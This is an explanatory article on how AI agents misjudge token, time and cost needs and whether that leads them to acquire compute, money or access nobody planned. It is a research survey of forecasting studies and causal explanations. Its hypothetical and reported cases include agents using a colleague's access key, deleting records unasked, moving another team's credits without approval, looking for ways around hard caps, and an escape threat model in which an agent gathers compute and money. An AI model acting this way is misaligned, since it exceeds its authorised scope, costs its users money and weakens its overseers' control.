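# How resource misestimation by AI agents can lead to unplanned acquisition of compute, money or access

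## What an agent spends and what counts as acquiring more

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works through a task in repeated steps and uses tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a cloud account. People give agents jobs like repairing software, processing data, booking travel and ordering stock. Every job uses resources, and usually nobody knows exactly how much beforehand. Resource misestimation is the difference between what someone expected a job to need and what it actually needs. An agent that finds partway through a job that it needs more than expected can respond in several ways, including by obtaining resources that nobody planned to give it, such as a second rented machine, a longer time limit, a colleague's password or more money.

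It is still unclear how often unplanned acquisition happens and whether misestimation causes it. Both answers depend on what an agent uses up, which software tracks that use, and which kinds of acquisition count.

### The agent loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the resulting text, the prompt, to the model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists files. After a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again.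 The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. That message usually reports the result, but it can also be a question to the user, so an agent can stop and ask without any special feature.

Anthropic's *agent loop*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, gives a small example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude runs the tests in its first turn and gets three failures. It reads the program and its test file in the second turn, then edits the program and reruns the tests in the third. The tests now pass, and Claude reports success in a fourth turn. A developer who had capped this run at two turns would have paid for the reading without getting a fix. Larger requests can take dozens of tool calls, and a developer can't tell how many from the wording of the request.

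Underestimating the number of steps also leads to a larger underestimate of the tokens read, because the model rereads a growing prompt at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and a total of $1{,}000 \times n(n+1)/2$ after $n$ steps. Ten steps come to 55,000 tokens and twenty to 210,000, so someone who expects ten steps when the task takes twenty underestimates the tokens read by almost a factor of four. Bolin explains that prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, makes the computation grow roughly linearly with the number of steps. Changing the agent's tools in mid-conversation can invalidate the cache, and the next step then takes much more computation.

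The harness is the software around the model. The model only produces text; the harness runs the commands, counts the usage and can end the run. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four elements: the loop, an interface to tools, management of the text that the model receives at each step, and at least one control that doesn't depend on the model obeying it. A sentence in the prompt asking the agent to spend under five dollars doesn't meet the last requirement, because it is a soft limit, which the agent can exceed. Code that refuses the next action once spending reaches five dollars is a hard cap, which does meet it.

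*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists budget control among eleven main aspects of harness engineering, alongside memory, permissions and rules for stopping. Many of the others affect cost too. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), the harness directly affects how many tokens and tool calls a task takes and whether the agent gets stuck in unproductive loops, and updating it can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. A cost forecast therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a careful forecast based on past runs may be wrong once the harness is updated.

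When a conversation nears the maximum length that the model can process, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this step. An agent could therefore exceed a spending limit set in the opening request because the limit is no longer in its prompt.

### What an agent uses up

The resources a model uses most directly are tokens and tool calls. An agent also takes wall-clock time, the time that passes for the person waiting. It may spend money directly, or rent machines from a cloud provider, which charges for as long as they run. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a software layer that runs agents and controls what they can do, tracks resources in more detail, including bytes read and written, processor time and peak memory.

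*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an agent's internal and external budgets. The internal budget limits what the agent's own computation uses, mainly tokens, and the external budget limits what its actions commit in the world, such as money, rented machines or stock. An agent can use little of one budget and a lot of the other. It needs perhaps a hundred tokens to write a purchase order for ten thousand dollars' worth of goods, but it may reason for hours about a puzzle without committing anything outside its own computation.

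For anything that gets used up, the bookkeeping is subtraction. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives an agent one allowance of tool calls and another of output tokens, and lowers each after every step:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - C(a_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is what remains of an allowance at step $t$, $C(a_t)$ is the amount used by the action at that step, and $R_t$ is the amount needed to finish from step $t$ onwards. The shortfall is $R_t - b_t$ when that is positive. A harness can count $b_t$, but nobody knows $R_t$ until the job is over, so any judgement about a shortfall during the run rests on an estimate of $R_t$.

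As long as the agent keeps to one course of work, each step lowers $R_t$ and $b_t$ by the same amount, so the shortfall exists from the first step and stays constant. The only change during the run is in how easily the agent, or anyone watching, could detect it. Only a different course, a smaller job or a larger allowance removes the shortfall.

Credentials (passwords and access keys) and permissions don't fit this arithmetic. An access key isn't depleted by use, and it matters because of what it gives access to. A budget can't determine whether an agent may hold one. *Agent libOS* also separates budgets from permissions. Its budgets limit how much permitted work may run, but a budget "does not authorize that work".

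### Overrun, acquisition and overreach

Discussions of agents that use a lot of resources often treat three events as one: a job uses more than forecast, an agent exceeds a limit, and an agent obtains something it did not have when it started. Either of the first two is an overrun, provided that the agent draws on resources already within its reach. The third is an acquisition, which the user may or may not have authorised. The authorised scope is the set of actions and resources the user has allowed, expressly or by clear implication. Any action outside that scope is overreach, whatever the motive.

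Suppose a user asks an agent to clean and merge a year of sales records. The forecast is one hour on one rented machine, at two dollars an hour. The user's limit is two machine-hours unless the table gives another figure. The agent has a key to a cloud account that lets it rent more machines.

| What happens | Above forecast? | Above limit? | Anything acquired? | Within scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
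| The job takes 90 minutes on the one machine | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The user allows 45 minutes; the job takes the forecast hour | No | Yes | No | No |
| The agent rents a second machine and finishes in 30 minutes | No | No | A machine | Depends on the instructions |
| Half the records remain after 50 minutes; the agent rents a second machine, and the user had allowed up to three | Yes | No | A machine | Yes |
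| The agent finds a colleague's access key and finishes early on the colleague's idle machine | No | No | A key and a machine | No |
| The job runs to plan, then the agent deletes the original records unasked | No | No | No | No |

The 30-minute finish is the case most likely to mislead. Running two machines for half an hour each uses one machine-hour, so the bill is still two dollars. The agent rented the second machine to finish sooner, but an observer who sees only the new machine might wrongly infer that the agent ran short.

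Renting a machine under the three-machine allowance is unplanned but authorised, because the user had provided for the possibility. A study that counted every extra machine as misconduct would misclassify this one. Using the colleague's key is unauthorised, even though it lowers the user's bill. Price is also a poor guide to whether an ordinary purchase is authorised. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe a hypothetical purchase that stays within its twenty-dollar limit but returns an administrator's credential when the task called for one read-only machine.

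Overrun and acquisition are easy to confuse when the resource is time. An agent that works for 60 minutes under a 45-minute limit has overrun. If it instead changes the scheduler's setting to three hours, it has acquired a longer limit, even if it still works for only 60 minutes.

The Model Spec (OpenAI, October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, called for an agreed scope covering the time, money, data and access that a task may take, with recorded fields such as a maximum cost and a latest time. If the task did not fit that scope, the model was to notify the user and seek approval. The Model Spec also listed resource acquisition, along with hacking and deception, among the high-risk activities that need explicit authorisation, which is stricter than the "clear implication" standard above.

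Another rule in that version barred models from accumulating compute or credentials as an end in itself, but let them consider doing so where it was strictly instrumental to the user's instructions. An agent that rents a machine because the sales records are taking too long isn't trying to accumulate anything, so the rule about ends probably wouldn't cover it, but the rule about scope would. Both rules are described here as they were worded before OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a reorganised version of the spec in October 2026.

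### From a low forecast to an acquisition

Misestimation leads to unplanned acquisition only if five causal links all hold, and each link needs its own evidence.

1. *The forecast is too low.* To test this, researchers have to record forecasts before work starts and compare them with what finishing really cost. Costs that land above the forecast much more often than below it would confirm the link. Errors spread evenly on both sides would weaken it, though a few very large underestimates could still cause trouble. It also matters who made the forecast, since a user's bad guess is no evidence about the agent's judgement.

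2. *A shortfall arises.* A low forecast produces one only if somebody set the allotment close to it. The 90-minute job had a two-hour limit, so the forecast was wrong and nothing ran short. Where a developer sets no limit, Claude's loop runs until the model finishes on its own, according to Anthropic, and the error appears as a larger bill. The confirming observation is a run whose allotment followed the forecast and gave out before the work was done. Shortfalls have other sources too: the 45-minute limit was too short for a perfectly accurate forecast.

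3. *The agent notices, or does not.* Evidence here means the agent's own estimates of the remaining cost, taken during the run and set against the true figure, or remarks in its working notes that time or money is running out. If agents acquire resources with no sign of having noticed a shortfall, the shortfall is probably not their reason. An agent that never notices one will more likely overrun, or hit a hard cap in the middle of a step.

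4. *The agent responds.* It can carry on, replan, stop, ask or acquire. The informative experiment gives the same agent the same task twice, once with ample resources and once with too few, and changes nothing else. If acquisitions become more common under scarcity, the link holds. If agents rent extra machines equally often in both conditions, scarcity is not what drives them, and better forecasts would not help much.

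5. *Access makes the acquisition possible.* Here the experiment holds the shortfall fixed and varies what the agent can reach. Acquisitions that disappear along with the cloud key would confirm the link; an agent that obtains machines without any key has found a route that nobody gave it. Attempts belong in the count as well as successes. When a harness refuses a tool call, Anthropic reports, Claude typically tries another approach or says that it could not proceed, and those two reactions point in quite different directions.

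Researchers have so far measured these links separately, and no known study follows a single run from a low forecast to an unplanned acquisition. Multiplying the separate results together would not fill the gap. The chance that a run goes the whole way is

$$P(F)\,P(S \mid F)\,P(N \mid F,S)\,P(A \mid F,S,N)$$

where $F$ is a low forecast, $S$ a shortfall, $N$ the agent noticing it and $A$ an acquisition in response, with the agent's access held fixed. Each factor after the first applies only to runs that have already passed through the earlier stages. An experiment that simply hands an agent too small a budget says something about the last factor, but its agents never made the forecast that was supposed to start the trouble.

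## Four explanations of why agents take more than planned

A low forecast is only one possible reason for an agent to take more than anyone planned. An agent that rents a second machine for the sales records may have underestimated the work. It may also have assumed that the user would allow a second machine, met no limit that would have stopped it, or had a reason to gather resources that had little to do with sales records. Each explanation has its defenders and its own remedy. Better forecasts, for example, will help little if the problem is how agents read their instructions.

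### Poor estimation

Lin and colleagues argue that an agent which can't estimate what it will need can't decide when to abandon a hopeless task, when to request more resources, or how to divide a budget among the parts of a job. They compare a good agent to a project manager who re-estimates the remaining time at every milestone, gives the estimate as a range, and warns people when the project can no longer finish. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that with a forecast, users could choose a cheaper model, and providers could set a cap or send an alert before a large bill arrives. They also suspect that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task, and so keep exploring, retrying and rereading.

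A small example shows how this can go wrong without any single foolish decision. Suppose a finished job is worth ten dollars to the user, and the agent always expects to need two more dollars to finish it. Carrying on looks worthwhile, so the agent spends the two dollars, finds the job unfinished and makes the same estimate again. After six rounds it has spent twelve dollars on a ten-dollar job. The agent carries on as long as

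$$V > \hat{R}_t$$

where $V$ is the value of finishing and $\hat{R}_t$ is the agent's estimate, at step $t$, of the remaining cost. Money already spent doesn't enter the comparison, and it shouldn't, because stopping won't bring it back. With $V$ fixed, only the estimate can stop the agent, and an estimate that is always too low never does. Renting another machine can be one of those two-dollar steps, and in this way an error about cost becomes an acquisition.

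Overestimates can also cause acquisitions. An agent that wrongly expects the sales records to need five machines will rent five at the start, without ever running short. Researchers who looked only for shortages would miss this case.

Poor estimation doesn't explain why an agent that knows it is short of resources takes more instead of asking. A builder who runs out of bricks has probably estimated badly, but if he then uses his neighbour's bricks without asking, something else has gone wrong too.

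### A permissive reading of authority

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that family of models, attributes misaligned behaviour in coding work to a mix of overeagerness to complete the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything the user has not "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" as allowed.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a problem of authorisation rather than a lack of capability. An agent can complete its task and still do damage by taking steps that made sense for the goal but that the user never authorised. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. In their main example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. If the agent deletes everything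 old, it completes the task but loses the passwords.

They define an overeager action $op$ formally:

$$op \notin A \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. The two $\Delta\Sigma$ terms stand for what the action changes and what it reads, and $R_{\text{sensitive}}$ is a list of sensitive places, such as folders of access keys. An action is overeager if it lies outside $A$ and either changes something or reads from a sensitive place. The definition doesn't include cost, so going over a forecast isn't overeager in itself. A refused attempt usually doesn't count because it changes nothing, although it may reveal just as much about how the agent interprets its instructions.

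A user's instructions neither allow nor forbid most of what an agent could do, because the user never thought of it. A cautious agent treats those actions as forbidden, while a permissive one treats them as allowed. Developers have good reasons to avoid extreme caution, since an agent that asks before opening every file saves no time. They also want agents to persist when something fails, and OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is part of the problem.

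An agent that assumes it may use anything nobody has ruled out can take too much even when it isn't short of resources. It might use a colleague's idle machine because it's convenient, even with hours to spare.

### Missing limits

Engineers who run cloud accounts tend to begin their explanation with the account's safeguards. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports their complaints that these safeguards are designed for mistakes made at human speed, and that billing data can arrive a day after the spending.

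An agent's speed can make a mistake much more expensive before anyone notices it. A person who forgets to switch off a two-dollar-an-hour machine owes 48 dollars after a day. An agent stuck in a loop that rents another such machine every ten minutes, and never releases one, has 144 machines after a day and owes 3,480 dollars. An alert that arrives after a day is nearly useless against the agent's mistake, even though it is good enough for the person's.

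Researchers who work on access control make a similar argument about permissions. Zhu and Wang's hypothetical purchase included an administrator's credential despite a price limit, so someone has to decide in advance what access a purchase may give the agent, and software has to check each purchase against that decision.

This explanation doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the model. Every agent makes some mistakes, and its access determines how much damage each one can do. InfoQ's article gives the same explanation for spending by thieves who use stolen keys, even though a thief hasn't misjudged a task or misread an instruction. Some research on loss of control takes a similar approach. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), Stix and colleagues studied a system's permissions, its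 available actions and the setting in which it runs, because researchers understand too little about how models' own capabilities and tendencies contribute.

Missing limits can explain why an agent succeeded in acquiring resources and how much it acquired, but not why it tried to acquire them. An account without limits would rarely lead to unplanned acquisition if agents rarely tried.

### Resource-seeking as a means to almost any goal

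The remaining explanation is older than language-model agents. In a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems will seek more space, time, energy and matter because these help with almost any goal (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs computing power to run its program and could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to acquire both, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

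In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis, which he calls instrumental convergence. The thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, better technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, though filing them helps with many goals. The argument is about what an agent has reason to do, and it doesn't require the agent to feel anything like hunger or greed.

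Its core fits in a line of mathematics. Let $X(r)$ be the set of plans open to an agent with resources $r$, and let $u_g(x)$ measure how well plan $x$ serves goal $g$. The best the agent can do is

$$V_g(r) = \max_{x \in X(r)} u_g(x)$$

If a larger stock of resources $r'$ leaves every earlier plan open and adds new ones, then $V_g(r') \geq V_g(r)$ for every goal $g$. Nobody needs to know the goal to draw that conclusion. But the two sides can be equal, and acquiring has a cost $c$, which includes effort and the consequences of being caught. The agent gains only if

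$$V_g(r') - V_g(r) > c$$

Bostrom discusses cases where this inequality holds and cases where it doesn't. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after making them, to recount them again and again, if it gives up nothing by doing so and has no better option. Agents without an easy way to acquire or use resources may often find that getting more isn't worth what they would have to give up.

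Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing its goals. The mathematics above shows one way this can happen. An agent that spends an hour obtaining a machine can no longer carry out plans that needed that hour, so whether it is better off depends on its goals. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which an agent cleaning sales records doesn't have.

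Omohundro expects rational systems to use resources efficiently as well as to acquire them, so an agent that rents machines and leaves them idle is better explained by poor estimation than by his argument. Renting a machine to process the sales records is ordinary reasoning about means and ends. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that evidence of such reasoning within a task doesn't by itself establish that agents with different final goals converge on the same behaviour.

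Even so, the thesis is central to much current work on loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Uuk and colleagues use the thesis to define power-seeking as the tendency of a strongly goal-directed system to gather resources, protect itself and resist interference. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned agents, uses the thesis to list situations that might provoke bad behaviour. The list includes less compute, lost access to data and tighter permissions as threats to resource acquisition, so cutting an agent's budget could itself provoke bad behaviour.

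*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes two threat models. In one, an agent escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, money and other resources, causing harm as a side effect. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond what its operators intended. Today's agents already have the capabilities this second model requires. The paper also mentions hybrids, such as an authorised system that starts to acquire outside resources without permission. Its escape scenario begins with legitimate-looking requests for more computing power. An agent that has honestly run short might send the same requests, so an observer couldn't tell from the requests alone which explanation was right.

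### What each explanation predicts

Four changes to a run would help distinguish the explanations: giving the agent an accurate forecast without changing its allotment, specifying which resources it may use, adding a hard cap, and supplying far more than the job needs. Defenders of these explanations have mostly not published predictions about what each change would do, so the entries below give the predictions that follow from their arguments.

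| Explanation | Accurate forecast | Scope spelled out | Hard cap added | Plentiful resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor estimation | Fewer acquisitions; the agent asks, stops or picks a cheaper plan at the start | Overruns continue, since the wording doesn't reveal the cost | The run ends unfinished, often without warning | Shortages disappear; an agent that overestimates still rents too much |
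| Permissive reading | Little change | A large fall, at least for whatever the wording covers | The agent tries routes that the cap doesn't cover and nobody forbade | Less need for extras, but the agent still takes convenient ones |
| Missing limits | One kind of mistake disappears and others still get through | Little change, since wording can't stop a purchase | Acquisitions stop at the cap, whatever led to them | Mistakes cost as much as the account allows |
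| Resource-seeking | The agent acquires earlier and plans it better | The agent complies while breaking the rule costs more than it gains | The agent looks for a way around the cap | The agent goes on acquiring beyond what the job needs |

An agent with an accurate forecast knows from the start if its allotment is too small for the job. If poor estimation is the main reason agents take more than planned, we would expect this agent to ask for more or plan a smaller job. If it takes a second machine anyway, at the first step instead of the fiftieth, poor estimation was not the main problem.

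The clearest way to distinguish poor estimation from resource-seeking is to observe an agent that has more than enough resources, because it has no shortage to respond to. If the agent takes nothing extra, that counts against resource-seeking as an explanation of its behaviour, but only weakly against the general thesis. Bostrom allows that acquiring resources sometimes isn't worthwhile, and the agent may have judged that it wasn't in this case.

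Clear wording helps distinguish permissive reading from resource-seeking, but a hard cap doesn't, since both lead to attempts to get around it. An agent that reads its instructions permissively should stop once the user rules something out, whereas a resource-seeking agent should stop only while obedience serves its goal. The prediction about caps goes slightly beyond Omohundro's argument. He said that an intelligent system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve", but he was discussing barriers against self-modification, and most agents have much less reason to resist a spending limit.

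### Which explanations can hold together

Several of these explanations can be true of the same run. Suppose an agent expects to process the sales records in an hour, and half of them remain after 50 minutes. It finds a colleague's access key and uses it, because nobody has mentioned other people's keys. The key gives access to an account with no spending limit, and the agent rents ten machines. With an accurate forecast, the agent might have asked for more time at the start. An instruction forbidding the use of other people's keys might have stopped it later, and a limit on the colleague's account would have kept the bill small. It is more useful to ask how often each of these corrections would have prevented the outcome than to look for a single cause.

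Missing limits can combine with any of the other three explanations, because they leave an agent free to take more than planned when one of the others leads it to try. Permissive reading also combines easily with ordinary reasoning about means and ends, as when an agent sees that a machine would be useful and assumes it is allowed to use it.

Poor estimation is harder to reconcile with the full resource-seeking argument. The rational system Omohundro describes studies itself closely and wastes nothing, while an agent that estimates badly doesn't know what resources its next hour of work will use. A real agent could have some of both tendencies, but the worse its estimates, the less it resembles that system and the weaker the case for applying Omohundro's conclusions to it.

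Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed an experiment that separates some of these causes. Each task has an official route and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the approval the finance rules require. The researchers change one condition at a time. Comparing clear rules with vague ones tests whether the agent reads the rules permissively. Comparing a useful shortcut with a useless one, when the rules permit both, tests whether usefulness matters. Blocking the official route shows what the agent does when it can't finish legitimately. None of these comparisons changes the agent's forecast, so the experiment doesn't test poor estimation. The researchers also caution that their label for taking the shortcut describes the action, not its cause.

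### Where the explanations part

Poor estimation can be the main cause only if agents misjudge the resources a task will need, and it can lead to a shortage only if they underestimate them. The other three explanations could all hold even if agents forecast perfectly.

If agents acquire machines without ever noticing a shortfall while they work, the likelier reasons are an overestimate, a permissive reading or a general tendency to gather resources.

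When an agent knows it is short of resources, poor estimation alone doesn't explain why it would take more instead of asking. Frequent requests for more money or time would suggest that better forecasts could solve much of the problem. If agents often take more without asking, how they treat permission also needs explaining. Obstacles unrelated to budgets, such as a failed login, provide a separate check. If an agent responds by searching for someone else's password while it has plenty of time and money left, a shortage of either can't explain why it overreached.

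The explanations also lead to different views on whether limits must be enforced from outside the agent. If the agent estimates poorly, training might improve its estimates. If it reads its instructions too permissively, clearer instructions or different training might correct that. Engineers who blame missing limits want outside limits in either case, because even a rare mistake can do a lot of damage at machine speed. Those who fear resource-seeking also want outside limits, but they expect a sufficiently capable agent to look for ways around them.

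## Whether agents underestimate costs before they start

Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens a job will take and overestimate how long it will take. Token limits based on an agent's own forecasts would therefore often be too low, and time limits too high. Researchers have mostly measured the two kinds of forecast on different agents and tasks, so nobody knows how often both errors occur on the same job.

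### Token forecasts

Bai and colleagues tested agents' forecasts of their own token use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. Eight models from 2025 attempted every problem four times. When forecasting, the same agents kept their tools, so they could read the code and run its existing tests, but they had to return a token estimate instead of a fix.

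All eight models underestimated their token use on most problems. The gap was widest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use rose into the millions. The forecasts gave some indication of which problems would use more tokens. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means that a straight-line fit to the forecasts accounts for about 15% of the variation in actual use.

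The correlation between forecast and actual costs doesn't show whether an agent underestimates. An agent that always forecast half the true cost would have a perfect correlation, but a budget set at its forecast would run out halfway through every job.

The forecasting prompt included a worked example that ended in an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, and agents might have stayed close to that number. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the example. They used only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, because most of the other models no longer followed the instruction to forecast. The underestimates became worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had made the forecasts more accurate.

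Forecasting also uses tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the job, without producing the best forecasts. Sonnet 4.5's forecast used about a third as many tokens as the job, and GPT-5.2's used less than 6% as many.

Somewhat newer models still forecast their token use poorly. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On 144 of the SWE-bench problems, GPT-5.4's forecasts were off by 152,000 tokens on average, while its median run used about 245,000 tokens in one harness and 315,000 in another. The agents also gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time, but on tasks run repeatedly, the ranges contained it 53% of the time.

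Someone who sets a limit at the top of such a range expects about one run in twenty to exceed it. If half of the misses were above the range, nearly one run in four would exceed it. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many misses were high and how many were low, so we can't tell from their results whether newer agents still underestimate costs. Lin and colleagues found similar optimism in estimates that agents made partway through a job.

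### Why token costs are easy to underestimate

Much of the difficulty comes from the growing prompt that the agent rereads at every step. If a job starts with a prompt of $c$ tokens and each step adds $g$ more, then after $n$ steps the model has read

$$I(n) = cn + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With 10,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 added per step, the first step reads 10,000 tokens and the thirtieth reads 68,000. Thirty steps come to 1.17 million tokens and sixty steps to 4.14 million, so twice the steps cost about 3.5 times as much.

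An agent that correctly predicts the number of steps can still underestimate its total token use if it overlooks the growth in tokens per step. If it assumes that all thirty steps will use 10,000 tokens, as the first does, it will forecast 300,000 tokens, about a quarter of the actual total.

Even an agent that correctly predicts the average number of steps will underestimate average token use. Suppose a job is equally likely to take 15 steps or 45. The agent forecasts 30 steps, which would use 1.17 million tokens. But the short run uses 360,000 tokens and the long run uses 2.43 million, so the average is about 1.4 million.

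Prompt caching lowers the bill, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. When Bai and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million new input tokens for GPT-5 and a tenth of that for cached ones. If the cache worked perfectly, input would cost about 22 cents for the 30-step job and about 66 cents for the 60-step job, three times as much for twice the steps. For Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that rereading cached tokens was the largest part of the bill in every phase of the work, even though an output token cost roughly 80 times as much as a cached one.

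Text that an agent reads early also uses more tokens than text it reads late, because it stays in the prompt for more steps. In Ouyang and colleagues' formula, if one stretch of work adds $g_A$ tokens to the prompt and $n_B$ steps follow, those steps read an extra $n_B g_A$ tokens. An agent that opens a 20,000-token log file with 25 steps to go adds half a million tokens to the job. To forecast this before starting, the agent would need to know which files it will open, how long they are and how much work will remain afterwards.

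For some jobs, most of this is known at the start. In one test set that Ouyang and colleagues used, the agent answers questions about a long document that is already in the task. Their own statistical predictor, which learns from past runs, predicted GPT-5.4's token use on these tasks before each run began, with an error of only 4.2% of the average. For exam-style questions, the error was 15.8%.

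### Lucky runs, unlucky runs and failures

Token use also varies when the same agent repeats the same job. Bai and colleagues' abstract gives the extreme, differences of up to thirtyfold, while a figure in the paper shows an average difference of about twofold. For the figure, they divided the cost of the most expensive of an agent's four runs on each problem by the cost of the cheapest, then averaged these ratios over the 500 problems.

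With a twofold spread, a forecast in the middle would miss each of the four runs by a factor of at most about 1.4. With a thirtyfold spread, even the best possible forecast would miss at least one run by a factor of about 5.5. This random variation can cause a shortfall without any error of judgement, because a limit set at a job's average resource use will be too low for runs that happen to use more. But it doesn't explain why agents forecast too low on most problems.

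Failure may explain part of the underestimation. Every model solved 230 of the problems and no model solved another 100, and the models generally used more tokens on the unsolved ones. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi-K2. The forecasting prompt asked what it would take to complete the job from start to finish, so an agent that answered it literally would have left out the tokens used in trying and failing. The models may also have used more tokens on the unsolved problems because those problems were larger.

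More expensive runs often involved repeatedly viewing and editing the same files. Across each agent's four attempts at a problem, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The extra tokens in an expensive run are therefore often a sign of trouble the agent didn't expect when it made its forecast.

Human estimates of difficulty are also weak predictors of agents' token use. Software experts rated how long each problem would take a professional developer, and their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the agents' token use. About 11% of the problems rated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. A user who sets a budget by how hard a job looks will often be wrong.

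### Time forecasts

When agents misjudge how long a task will take, they usually overestimate. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs without a time limit. The tasks ranged from exam questions to editing slides, repairing software and reproducing research. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

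| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Typical miss, in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Average ratio of forecast to running time | About 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Log-log slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

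The typical miss is a geometric-mean deviation. For each task, the researchers divided the larger of the forecast $F_i$ and the running time $T_i$ by the smaller, and they averaged these ratios by multiplying them and taking the root:

$$D = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \max\!\left(\frac{F_i}{T_i}, \frac{T_i}{F_i}\right)\right)^{1/N}$$

A $D$ of 1 means perfect forecasts. For a 10-minute job, forecasts of 20 minutes and 5 minutes both count as twofold misses. Because $D$ treats the two alike, the table also includes the average ratio of forecast to running time, again a geometric mean, which shows whether forecasts tended to be too high or too low.

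The slope measures whether forecasts grow in step with the jobs. It is the $\beta$ in a line fitted to the logarithms:

$$\log F = \alpha + \beta \log T$$

If $\beta$ is 1, a job that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as high. If $\beta$ is 0, the forecast doesn't depend on the job's length.

Two imaginary agents show why one measure isn't enough. Four jobs take 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes. The first agent always forecasts double the true time, and the second always forecasts 15 minutes. Both agents' typical error is a factor of exactly 2, but the slope is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A user could correct the first agent's forecasts by halving them, but the second agent's forecasts contain no information about the individual job.

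The real agents are more like the one that doubles. Their slopes are all fairly close to 1, so they can tell long jobs from short ones, and Sol's larger error comes mostly from consistently overestimating by a factor of about three. Slopes were much lower in an earlier test by the same researchers, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from scratch. Both agents forecast roughly an hour and a half for most jobs, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. Opus 4.8 seemed well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, about a quarter of its average forecast.

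Most forecasts in the main test were too high, but between 17% and 37%, depending on the agent, were equal to or below the time the job actually took. So if each job's time limit were set at its forecast, a fair number of jobs would have just enough time or too little.

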